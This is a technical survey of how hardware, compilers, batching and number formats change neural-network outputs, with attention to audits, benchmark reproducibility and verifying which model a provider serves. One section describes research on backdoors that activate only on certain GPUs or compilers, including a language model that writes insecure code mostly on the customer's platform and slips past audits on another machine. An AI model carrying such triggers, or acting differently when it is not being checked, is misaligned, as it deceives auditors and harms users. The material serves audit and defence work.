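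Deep-learning compilers, which turn a trained network into a faster program for a particular chip, have a similarly small effect on ordinary classifiers. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled six such classifiers with three compilers, for a CPU and a GPU. At least 99.94 per cent of test images kept their labels. Each network's accuracy varied by no more than 0.02 percentage points among its compiled versions, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would hardly have noticed the changed labels. Changes are easier to find with a deliberate search. For 31 of 100 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face, the researchers found image patterns that changed the label after compilation at least 80 per cent of the time.

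A language model's output can vary more between setups. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, using three combinations of GPU, attention software and inference engine (the program that runs the model and handles requests). The probability of "Yes" was 38 per cent on one, 50 per cent on another and 56 per cent on the third, where the model's answer changed from no to yes.

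The largest reported differences come from a seven-billion-parameter medical language model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran it in a standard single-device setup and then on two GPUs with the serving software DeepSpeed. The outputs differed for about 26 per cent of 48,622 exam questions and 46 per cent of 16,407 questions from another collection. These figures don't distinguish changes in wording from changes in the medical answer, so the share of patients who would receive different advice could be much lower.

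When an auditor sees two platforms disagree, the cause may be a bug rather than rounding. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reports of silent errors in software for serving language models. It attributes only about 19 per cent of them to numerical precision, and the rest to faults in the serving framework, the model's code or the kernels.

### Identifying a platform from its answers

Because the differences are systematic, they can reveal what hardware a model is running on. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) identified the GPU type from a known model's output scores with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy. They could not tell an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, because the two cards computed the same results.

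Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of a model's answers to identify the engine, attention software and GPU that produced them. They tested 30 combinations of these components, using three models with three to seven billion parameters. With greedy decoding, they identified all three components every time, and 113 prompts were enough for at least one of the models. With random sampling, average accuracy fell to between 76 and 80 per cent for the engine and between 58 and 78 per cent for the GPU, compared with 25 and 33 per cent for guessing.

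An auditor could use this method to check whether a service runs on the platform the audit covered. But the auditor first needs to know the model and collect answers from reference copies of the likely setups, which is difficult if the provider uses private software.

### Models whose behaviour depends on the platform

Research from 2025 and 2026 showed that someone who controls the weights can make a model's behaviour depend on the platform:

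- Chen and colleagues produced image classifiers that behaved normally until an unmodified compiler processed them.
- Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, produced image classifiers that gave chosen images different labels on different GPUs.
- Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FLOATDOOR*, produced a language model that wrote insecure code far more often on one serving platform than on another.

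An audit on the wrong machine can miss such behaviour almost completely. In the language-model experiment, an H200 GPU represented the auditor's machine and an A100 the customer's. The model wrote insecure code in 15.7 per cent of a set of difficult programming tasks on the H200 and in 49.0 per cent on the A100. The rate before the final stage of tampering was 11.8 per cent, so the auditor would have seen only a modest increase. The final stage changed the model's scores on two general benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

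Inspecting the model before deployment didn't reveal backdoors that depend on the compiler either. Chen and colleagues ran four backdoor detectors on the uncompiled classifiers, and the results resembled those for clean networks.

### How the defences fared

After the tampering, the researchers also tried changing the model or the way it ran. The table shows how often the platform-dependent behaviour survived. Without a defence, it appeared in all or nearly all of these cases.

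| Defence | Where tested | How often the behaviour survived |
|---|---|---|
| Running a BF16 model in FP32 | Language model (Loose) | 0% |
| Running an FP32 model in mixed precision | Image classifiers (Möller) | About 10 to 25% |
| Changing the batch size | Image classifiers (Möller) | From near 0% to near 100% |
| Adding tiny noise to the input | Image classifiers (Möller) | Mostly survived |
| One step of further training | Image classifiers (Möller) | 0 to 6% |
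| Further training | Image classifiers (Chen) | 5 to 24%, against 1 to 10% for clean networks |
| Removing the smallest 10% of weights | Language model (Loose) | 0% |
| Adding small random noise to the weights | Language model (Loose) | 11 to 65% on average |

Higher precision alone does not protect a model. Möller and colleagues succeeded in about 94 per cent or more of their attempts with classifiers that ran in FP32 throughout, except on two platforms that computed identical results. The FP32 defence worked for the language model because its weights had been prepared for BF16, and changing the format altered the rounding that the behaviour depended on. An attacker who expected FP32 might prepare the weights for that format instead. The defence, which approximates a method called LayerCast, also slows the model considerably.

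For ordinary models, higher precision reduces the differences between platforms. Schlögl and colleagues found that 14 CPU platforms produced nine groups of results in single precision and four in double precision. Wang and colleagues raised the precision only in the layers where differences grew most, then searched for slightly altered medical images that one GPU handled correctly but a multi-GPU deployment got wrong. The search's average success rate across 16 combinations of model and serving software fell from 56 to 21 per cent, though for one combination it fell only from 93 to 86 per cent.

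Changing the batch size is unreliable because the result depends on the network and the pair of GPUs. Möller and colleagues prepared their classifiers with one image at a time, then filled batches with copies of the chosen image. The behaviour disappeared in some cases and was unchanged in others, and an operator could not know in advance which would happen.

**Input noise** has to be fairly large to suppress the behaviour. The behaviour persisted when Möller and colleagues changed each input value by up to about 1,000 floating-point steps, but faded quickly with larger changes. For an FP32 value between 0.5 and 1, 1,000 steps is about 0.00006, far less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Enough noise to suppress the behaviour may therefore leave accuracy unharmed, but an operator would have to check this for each model.

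Changing the weights worked best overall. Even a slight change is likely to break behaviour that depends on a particular pattern of rounding errors. In the GPU experiment, one training step on 256 clean images removed at least 94 per cent of the backdoors, and three steps removed more than 99 per cent. Further training was less successful against the compiler-dependent behaviour and left many of the accidental label changes in place. A search starting from 1,000 images still found between 88 and 126 patterns that reliably changed the label after compilation.

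Adding random noise had much less predictable effects than further training or removing weights. At the smallest noise level that Loose and colleagues tried, the behaviour survived in 39 per cent of cases on average, but the standard deviation across three random draws was 46 percentage points. Stronger noise removed almost all of the behaviour, but lowered the scores on both benchmarks by more than four percentage points.

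An auditor who changes the weights has to test and approve the changed version. The changed file will no longer match the publisher's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so the operator needs a new record of which weights passed.

All these results come from small models. The language-model defences were tested on a model with four billion parameters, using 200 prompts per platform, and only on a simple task in which the model emitted a different invisible marker on each platform. They were not tested on the insecure-code task. Most of the GPU experiments used one chosen image per network, on NVIDIA chips only, and the method became ineffective with more than four images. The attacker did not prepare the weights to withstand these defences in any of the three projects, so the figures may be too optimistic.

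### Testing on the serving platform

The most direct remedy is to run the audit on the platform that customers will use, with the same compiler, serving software, number format and range of batch sizes. This would also catch ordinary bugs in the serving software. Wang and colleagues propose a paired test, which runs the same weights and inputs on the evaluation and deployment platforms and counts the disagreements. The test can show whether the results of an existing audit are likely to hold on the deployment platform.

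Testing the model as deployed works well for behaviour that appears on many inputs. A test on the A100 would have revealed the high rate of insecure code, because the model needed no special prompt. Such testing is less likely to reveal behaviour that only rare inputs trigger. The tampered classifiers in the compiler experiment gave the same labels before and after compilation for more than 99.9 per cent of clean images, so an auditor could run thousands of ordinary images on the compiled version and see nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to search for unusual inputs on the compiled version, but compiled programs often lack the functions that such searches use.

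### What 1,000 successful prompts show

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that a service normally receives, runs them on platform A and finds no failures. If the true failure rate on A is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on platform A is at most about 0.3 per cent for prompts of this kind. The calculation gives no bound for platform B, because the auditor could have seen the same 1,000 successes on A even if every prompt failed on B.

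To say anything about B, the auditor has to assume that few prompts pass on A but fail on B. For the same distribution of prompts,

failure rate on B ≤ failure rate on A + share of prompts that pass on A and fail on B.

The last term is zero if the two platforms give identical outputs. It is reasonable to assume they do when the chip model, software versions, weight format, division of work and batch size all match, since Cankaya's tests under those conditions usually gave identical bits.

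When the platforms differ, a paired test can estimate the last term. Grading answers may require experts, but a computer can check whether two outputs are identical. Suppose the auditor runs another 30,000 random prompts on both platforms with greedy decoding and finds no differences. With 95 per cent confidence, the last term is then at most about 0.01 per cent, which makes the bound for B about 0.31 per cent. Each of the two bounds added together has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is at least 90 per cent.

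For the medical model, whose outputs differed on about a quarter of the exam questions, the same method would give a useless bound of more than 25 per cent. Many of the differing answers might be equally good, but the auditor would have to grade them to find out. It would probably be easier to grade 1,000 answers from platform B directly.

Without a paired test, the assumption is most plausible for an ordinary classifier from a trusted supplier, when most decisions have wide margins and the compiler keeps the same number format. It is much less plausible for a language model that writes long answers. It is unreasonable if the supplier may have prepared the weights with the auditor's platform in mind. In that case, even a paired test on A and B does not show how the model will behave on a third platform, and a software update that changes the arithmetic can make B effectively a third platform.

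## Benchmark scores that change with batch size and hardware

Evaluators who publish benchmark scores face the same problem as the auditor with 1,000 successful prompts, because they run a model on one machine and make a claim about its weights. Many try to remove chance by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and then report the score from a single run. Two studies from 2025 showed that another team may still get a different score. One counted the different answers a model gave to a single repeated request, and the other measured how much scores vary between setups.

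### Eighty answers to one request

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

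Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When a language model runs on one GPU, only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention involve long sums, so only their kernels needed changing.

**Normalization** rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the sum of their squares. A GPU with plenty of tokens to process assigns each token to one core, which computes the whole sum. When there are only a few tokens, an ordinary kernel splits each sum across several cores to keep more of them busy. The simplest batch-invariant kernel never splits a sum. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch takes little time to normalize.

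**Matrix multiplication** has the same problem with splitting. Tensor cores also have several instructions, for tiles of different sizes, that can add numbers in different orders. Libraries normally pick the instruction that suits the batch, and for a single request the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. Thinking Machines used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's library.

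**Attention** is the hardest because its sums run over all the earlier tokens in a text, and a server may process a text in several pieces. The server keeps its results for earlier tokens in a cache. Suppose there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, and a kernel works in blocks of 32. Handling the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 together takes four. The result therefore depends on how the server divided the text. The solution is to put the new tokens into the cache first and then process everything as one list.

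Long texts need a further change. A model generates one token per request at a time, so the GPU has to split the sum over earlier tokens to keep its cores busy. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces and makes them equal, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size instead. If that size is 256 tokens, 1,000 tokens always become three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

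These kernels were slow at first. A standard server running an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

### Twelve setups, one set of weights

Batch-invariant kernels make one server consistent, but a team that repeats an evaluation often has different GPUs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such changes in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, which also appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

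Two of the models were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The tests included AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500, which has 500 problems. The table gives the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, across the 12 setups. For answer length, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged the results.

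| Model and test | Accuracy, in points: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length, in tokens: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| The same model, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
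| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The study's best-known figures, 9 per cent in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length, are these standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. On the six A100 setups in BF16, the first model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 of the 30 problems. Its score ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 per cent, depending on batch size and the number of GPUs. In FP32 it solved 13 problems every time.

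In BF16, each reasoning model gave different answers to nearly every question, and the first difference came after an average of 32 to 77 tokens, depending on the model and test. In FP32, the first model's answers differed on 5.8 per cent of the MATH500 problems according to the study's tables, or 2.2 per cent according to its text. In those cases, the first difference came after about 1,800 tokens on average, which leaves less of the answer to change.

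The changes start where a model's top two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a BF16 model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another setup, "have" moved ahead at the same position, with 46.65 per cent to 46.64 for "know". *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top tokens at 32,640 positions when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. In another FP16 test, all 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3 per cent of positions.

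### LayerCast

Running a model in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as running it in BF16. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast to save some of the memory. LayerCast stores the weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. Every BF16 number is also an FP32 number, so the conversion introduces no error.

LayerCast used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and was almost as stable. On the six A100 setups, the first model again solved 13 AIME'24 problems every time, and its MATH500 score varied only between 86.6 and 86.8 per cent. But LayerCast does no less arithmetic than full FP32, so it is still slower than BF16.

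Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. Even in full FP32, the two reasoning models' answers changed on 20 to 30 per cent of the medium and hard questions in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical answers, but only on the same hardware and software. They are therefore the better choice for repeating a run exactly on one server, while FP32 is more useful when other teams will use different GPUs.

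Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to leave a wider gap between its top two tokens. The share of answers to school mathematics problems that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This method seems poorly suited to evaluation, because it changes the model under test and most of the variation remains.

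### Rounding, random sampling and the choice of questions

On a 30-question test, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. To judge whether that matters, an evaluator has to compare it with the variation from random sampling, where a new seed gives different answers, and from the choice of questions. A different set of 30 questions, equally difficult on average, would give a different score even if the model's ability were the same.

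Let p be the probability that a model solves a particular question when it tries again. For n questions with K independent attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

V / n + S / (n × K),

where V is the variance of p from question to question and S is the average of p × (1 − p). The first term comes from the choice of questions, and more attempts don't reduce it. The second comes from re-running the model, and it shrinks as K grows.

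Take an invented model that always solves 10 of the 30 questions, never solves another 10, and solves the rest half the time. V is then about 0.167 and S about 0.083. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are:

| Attempts per question | From re-running | From the choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If rounding favours neither right nor wrong answers, changing the batch size or hardware mostly affects benchmark scores in roughly the same way as changing the random seed. When rounding changes an early token, it changes the rest of a long answer much as a different random draw would.

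The measurements fit this fairly well. The reasoning model's greedy scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the six A100 setups, close to the 5.3 in the example, and 11.8 points across the six L40S setups. Independent changes on 30 questions would give at most 9.1, even if every answer were a coin toss. A standard deviation estimated from six setups is uncertain by about a third, so the L40S figure was probably high partly by chance.

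Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. On AIME'24, with 16 attempts per question, the same model's average score had a standard deviation across setups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 attempts, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. They conclude that evaluators may need substantially more attempts with BF16 than with FP32. The 64-attempt results on AIME'24 don't support this, because scores varied more in FP32, and ordinary sampling can explain both figures. On MATH500, with four attempts, scores varied more in BF16, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points compared with 0.1 in FP32. Both are small compared with the uncertainty of about one point from the choice of 500 questions.

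An evaluator can separate the three sources with four comparisons:

1. Repeat the run with the same setup, seed and batches. The answers should be identical, and if they aren't, something is uncontrolled, such as atomic additions.
2. Keep the seed and change the GPUs or batch size. The differences are numerical.
3. Keep the setup and change the seed. The differences come from sampling, provided the batches stay the same.
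4. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30 results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. Doing this thousands of times estimates the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

If average scores differ between setups by no more than the random seeds would explain, there is no sign that rounding pushes the score in one direction, and more attempts will average out its effect. On a 30-question test with 64 attempts per question, that effect is then too small to matter for most purposes. It also matters less on a large test that is easy for the model. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, at three levels of server load. The load changed one model's final answers on 33 problems and another's on 16, but the scores moved by no more than 0.3 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

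Repeating a greedy run on the same setup gives the same answers, so the evaluator would see no variation and might report a misleading error of zero. Similarly, FP32 makes a score of 13 out of 30 easy to reproduce, but the score still comes from one attempt at each question. The way the model picks tokens can matter more than repeating the run or using FP32. The reasoning model averaged about 54 per cent on AIME'24 with random sampling, compared with 46 per cent over the six greedy A100 runs in BF16.

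If two models like the invented one are each run once on the test, run-to-run variation alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. A lead of two questions, or 6.7 points, is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

Repeated sampling also can't fix an error that always pushes the score in the same direction, such as one caused by a provider's faulty configuration. It doesn't help someone who needs to know what the model output on a particular occasion, either.

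### Refusals and other safety measures

Safety evaluations often depend on single decisions, such as whether a model refuses a request for help with a crime. The most direct evidence on such decisions comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which combines four experiments that used greedy decoding. The paper compares tests of knowledge and reasoning with safety tests, which covered harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into complying, and social bias.

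The first experiment used three models with one to three billion parameters. Changing the batch changed 0.51 per cent of the safety labels and 0.14 per cent of the others, but this gap overstated how fragile safety behaviour was. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. In most of the others, the model had still refused but in different words, and the scoring program had labelled the response differently. The corrected rate was 0.16 per cent, which is approximate because one person made these judgements.

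The difference between safety and other questions disappeared in a larger experiment with 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as other labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent across models. The share of a model's answers whose text changed predicted this rate, but the developer's safety training method did not. Answers changed from complying to refusing 159 times and from refusing to complying 81 times.

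A third experiment varied the content of the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect. Cankaya also found that the words in other requests never affected the result. But Kadadekar's experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and logs confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22 per cent of cases. Of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe answers, 28 were from safe to unsafe. The larger experiment found the opposite direction, and there were too few changes here to explain the difference.

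Kadadekar used an H100 GPU to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change in the first experiment. 22 labels changed with standard kernels, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused those changes.

At a rate of 0.16 per cent, changing the batch size would alter one or two labels in a test of 1,000 prompts. That would hardly affect a reported refusal rate of, say, 95 per cent, but a single changed label could disprove a claim that the model refused every request. Kadadekar tested mostly small models, and the results may not apply to large models, models spread over many GPUs or random sampling.

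### Deterministic modes in late 2026

Evaluators who run their own models can now switch on batch invariance in SGLang and vLLM, the two main open-source programs for serving language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's deterministic mode within weeks of the Thinking Machines article. In one test, prompts that shared the opening of a long text produced up to 18 different answers over 50 trials in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The mode also covers random sampling by generating the random numbers from a seed attached to each request, so the same request and seed give the same answer.

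vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes its mode as a beta version. It lists models from more than a dozen families as tested, and supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards as well as some AMD and Intel chips. An earlier version of the vLLM page required an H100 or newer. One remaining gap affects models that divide each layer among several GPUs. If the data they exchange has an unusual size, the program may still switch methods with the batch size, though none of the tested models has this problem.

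How much deterministic modes slow a model down depends heavily on the workload. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU. When Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs, the time per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times the standard time in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. The highest figures come from overloaded servers where requests were piling up.

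Xin and colleagues built Detent to reduce this slowdown. Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee reproducible results, because a server may choose between two of them according to batch size, and the two can round differently. The deterministic modes avoid this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the faster kernels and fixes only the values that make the choice depend on the batch. An operator tunes these values beforehand for the expected traffic and doesn't change them while the server is running. Detent's time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time, and its accuracy on GSM8K was statistically indistinguishable from that of SGLang's deterministic mode. Its answers can still change if the operator changes the hardware or the fixed values.

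At least one large developer has built batch invariance into its systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two attention kernels for generating text. One handles each text on a single core. The other spreads a text over several cores when too few texts remain to keep the GPU busy, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek calls the extra overhead negligible. It also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library and removed atomic additions from the parts of training where they had caused random differences. DeepSeek says it wanted to make debugging easier and keep results consistent between training and use.

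Customers of commercial services have much less control, because they can't choose the batch size and usually can't see which GPU or software handles a request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds still differed occasionally, mostly at a small number of token positions. An evaluator using such a service should therefore expect to reproduce an average score, within its error, but not every answer.

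### What an evaluation report must record

To repeat an evaluation word for word, another team needs:

- **The model:** the exact weights, their number format, and any compression, including the kernel that handles the compressed weights.
- **The hardware:** the GPU model, the number of GPUs and how they share the work. Dividing each layer among GPUs can change the result, but Cankaya found that giving each GPU a set of whole layers did not.
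- **The software:** the versions of CUDA, PyTorch and the serving program, the attention software, and any deterministic mode.
- **The text:** the full prompt, including the template that the serving program adds, the maximum answer length, and the settings for caching and for processing long prompts in pieces.
- **The choice of tokens:** the temperature, any other sampling settings and the seeds.
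- **The batch size at every step**, unless the kernels are batch-invariant.

The configured batch size is often only a maximum, and the actual size changes as requests arrive and finish. Cankaya points out that recording the actual size takes one integer each time the model runs, and that an auditor with this record can replay the computation without special kernels.

A successful check at one text length or batch size is weak evidence about others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences for texts of 512 tokens at any of the batch sizes they tried, so a test of only those texts would have suggested that the model was batch-invariant. For texts of 384 tokens, the gap between the top two scores changed at about 54 per cent of positions with batches of 8 or 16, but at none with batches of 32.

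A team can reproduce a score, though not necessarily the exact text, without matching every step of the arithmetic. It needs the prompts, sampling settings, number format, scoring program, number of attempts per question, and an error estimate with a list of the sources of variation it includes. The original report should also give the result of every attempt at every question, so that the team can see which answers changed and read them before deciding whether the model or the scoring program caused the change.

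## Checking which model a provider is running

People who use a model through an online service usually can't see any of these records. They receive text and a model name that the provider fills in. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that this name is only a claim. The provider may be running an older version, a compressed copy or a different model. It may also be running the right weights with the wrong settings, which seems to have happened in the two best-known incidents of 2025.

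### Kimi K2 and Claude

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its large model Kimi K2 so that other companies can offer it too. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot said that the model's performance varied between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. It released a test that focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to use a program such as a search engine. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends the same prompts to a vendor and compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity.

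The known causes were mostly not numerical. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores came from vendors or users choosing the wrong sampling settings. The company then found subtler differences between its own service and many others, but doesn't say what caused them.

An engineer who ran the published weights on the vLLM serving program gives a more detailed account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls in response to 4,000 test requests, and the vLLM setup produced 218. The engineer found three faults:

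- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just carried on with the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message was empty, the software inserted a stray piece of program data into the prompt.
- The program that reads tool calls rejected some because their labels had a slightly different format.

The weights were correct before and after the repairs, which raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these with an extra filter.

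Moonshot also expects numerical faults. Its newer set of six checks includes a long mathematics test meant to catch damage from compression and errors in the attention cache, which short tests can miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

The second incident involved Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's own account of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

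- **Routing.** An error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in, affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
- **Configuration.** A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models, in one case for nine days.
- **Compilation.** A bug in the compiler for the same chips affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It damaged a routine called approximate top-k, which quickly picks out the highest-scoring tokens.

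Only the compiler bug was in the numerical part of the system. Ordinary rounding changes which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied, but this bug, according to Karvonen and colleagues, kept the most likely tokens from being chosen at all. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic said the symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports confusing and hid the causes.

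Nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone had swapped the weights. A check of the weights alone would therefore have found nothing wrong.

### What weight attestation can prove

The simplest form of weight attestation is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, called its hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the hash of a provider's file matches the one from the model's publisher, an auditor can be confident that the files are identical. But the match doesn't show that the provider is running that file, and a dishonest provider can hash the published weights while running a different model.

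Hardware attestation ties the file to a machine. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed and that never leaves the chip. The process works roughly like this:

1. The machine hashes its software as it loads it.
2. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

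If the approved software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed report can include that hash. The report then shows which software and weights a particular device loaded. The auditor still needs to know that this device answered the customer. An encrypted connection that ends inside the device can establish that.

Neither method shows how the model computes its answers:

- **Number format.** A hash covers the format in which the file stores the weights, but a server can convert them after loading. In most of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, a start-up option in vLLM was enough to compress a model to 4 bits per weight, and another option stored the attention cache in 8 bits. The original file, and so its hash, stayed the same.
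- **Kernels.** Libraries choose many kernels while the model is running, depending on the batch size and the length of the text.
- **Sampling.** The temperature and other settings arrive with each request, and the weights don't determine what the server does with them.

A more thorough attestation could include every library and start-up option, which would rule out many undeclared changes. But it would not show that the approved software works correctly. For example, a server with Anthropic's compiler bug could have produced a valid signature for a program that picked the wrong tokens.

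### Token-DiFR

An auditor who wants to know what a server computed has to examine its output. If the auditor ran the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model, rounding differences would soon make the two answers diverge, even with the same random seed. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, therefore checks each token separately and measures how far it is from the one the trusted copy would have picked.

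The method relies on how serving programs such as vLLM make random choices. In Gumbel-max sampling, the program takes the model's score ℓᵢ for each token i, adds random noise gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

To get each gᵢ, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u). Noise with this distribution makes the program pick each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The seed determines all the values of u, so a provider and a verifier with the same seed add the same noise. If they also use the same sampling settings, they can pick different tokens only when their scores differ.

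The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the trusted copy in a single pass. This gives the scores at every position, typically three to five times faster than generating the text. It also keeps one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison, because the trusted copy is always given the provider's preceding words.

At each position, the verifier finds the token it would have picked and calculates

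gap = total of the expected token − total of the provider's token.

The gap is zero if the tokens are the same. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and there are only three possible tokens:

| Token | Verifier's score | u | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.30 | −0.186 | 4.814 |
| B | 4.10 | 0.62 | 0.738 | 4.838 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 2.367 |

The verifier expects B. If the provider returned A, the gap is 4.838 − 4.814 = 0.024, which rounding can easily explain. An honest provider whose scores for A and B came out as 5.02 and 4.09 would get totals of 4.834 and 4.828 and pick A. If the provider returned C, the gap is 2.471, far too large for ordinary rounding to explain.

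The seed leaves the provider almost no choice of token. Without it, C would hardly look suspicious, because the model gives the three tokens probabilities of about 69, 28 and 3 per cent, so an honest server would pick C about once in 30 tries.

Even honest servers sometimes produce a large gap, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. It caps very large values so that a few outliers don't dominate the average, and it gives the maximum value to any token that its own sampling settings would have excluded. A well-chosen cap sometimes cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

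The verifier then has to learn what averages to expect from honest servers. Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts on H200 GPUs with vLLM in BF16, and repeated this with A100 GPUs, with each model split across four GPUs, and with Hugging Face software. The verifier can use these results to set a threshold. If 99 per cent of honest batches have an average gap below 0.01, for example, flagging anything higher will wrongly accuse an honest provider in about 1 per cent of batches.

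### How much Token-DiFR can detect

In the experiments, the verifier ran vLLM on a single H200. The table shows the percentage of times it picked the same token as the provider.

| Provider's setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 99 | 99 | almost 100 |
| A100 instead of H200 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Hugging Face software | 99 | 99 | 95 |
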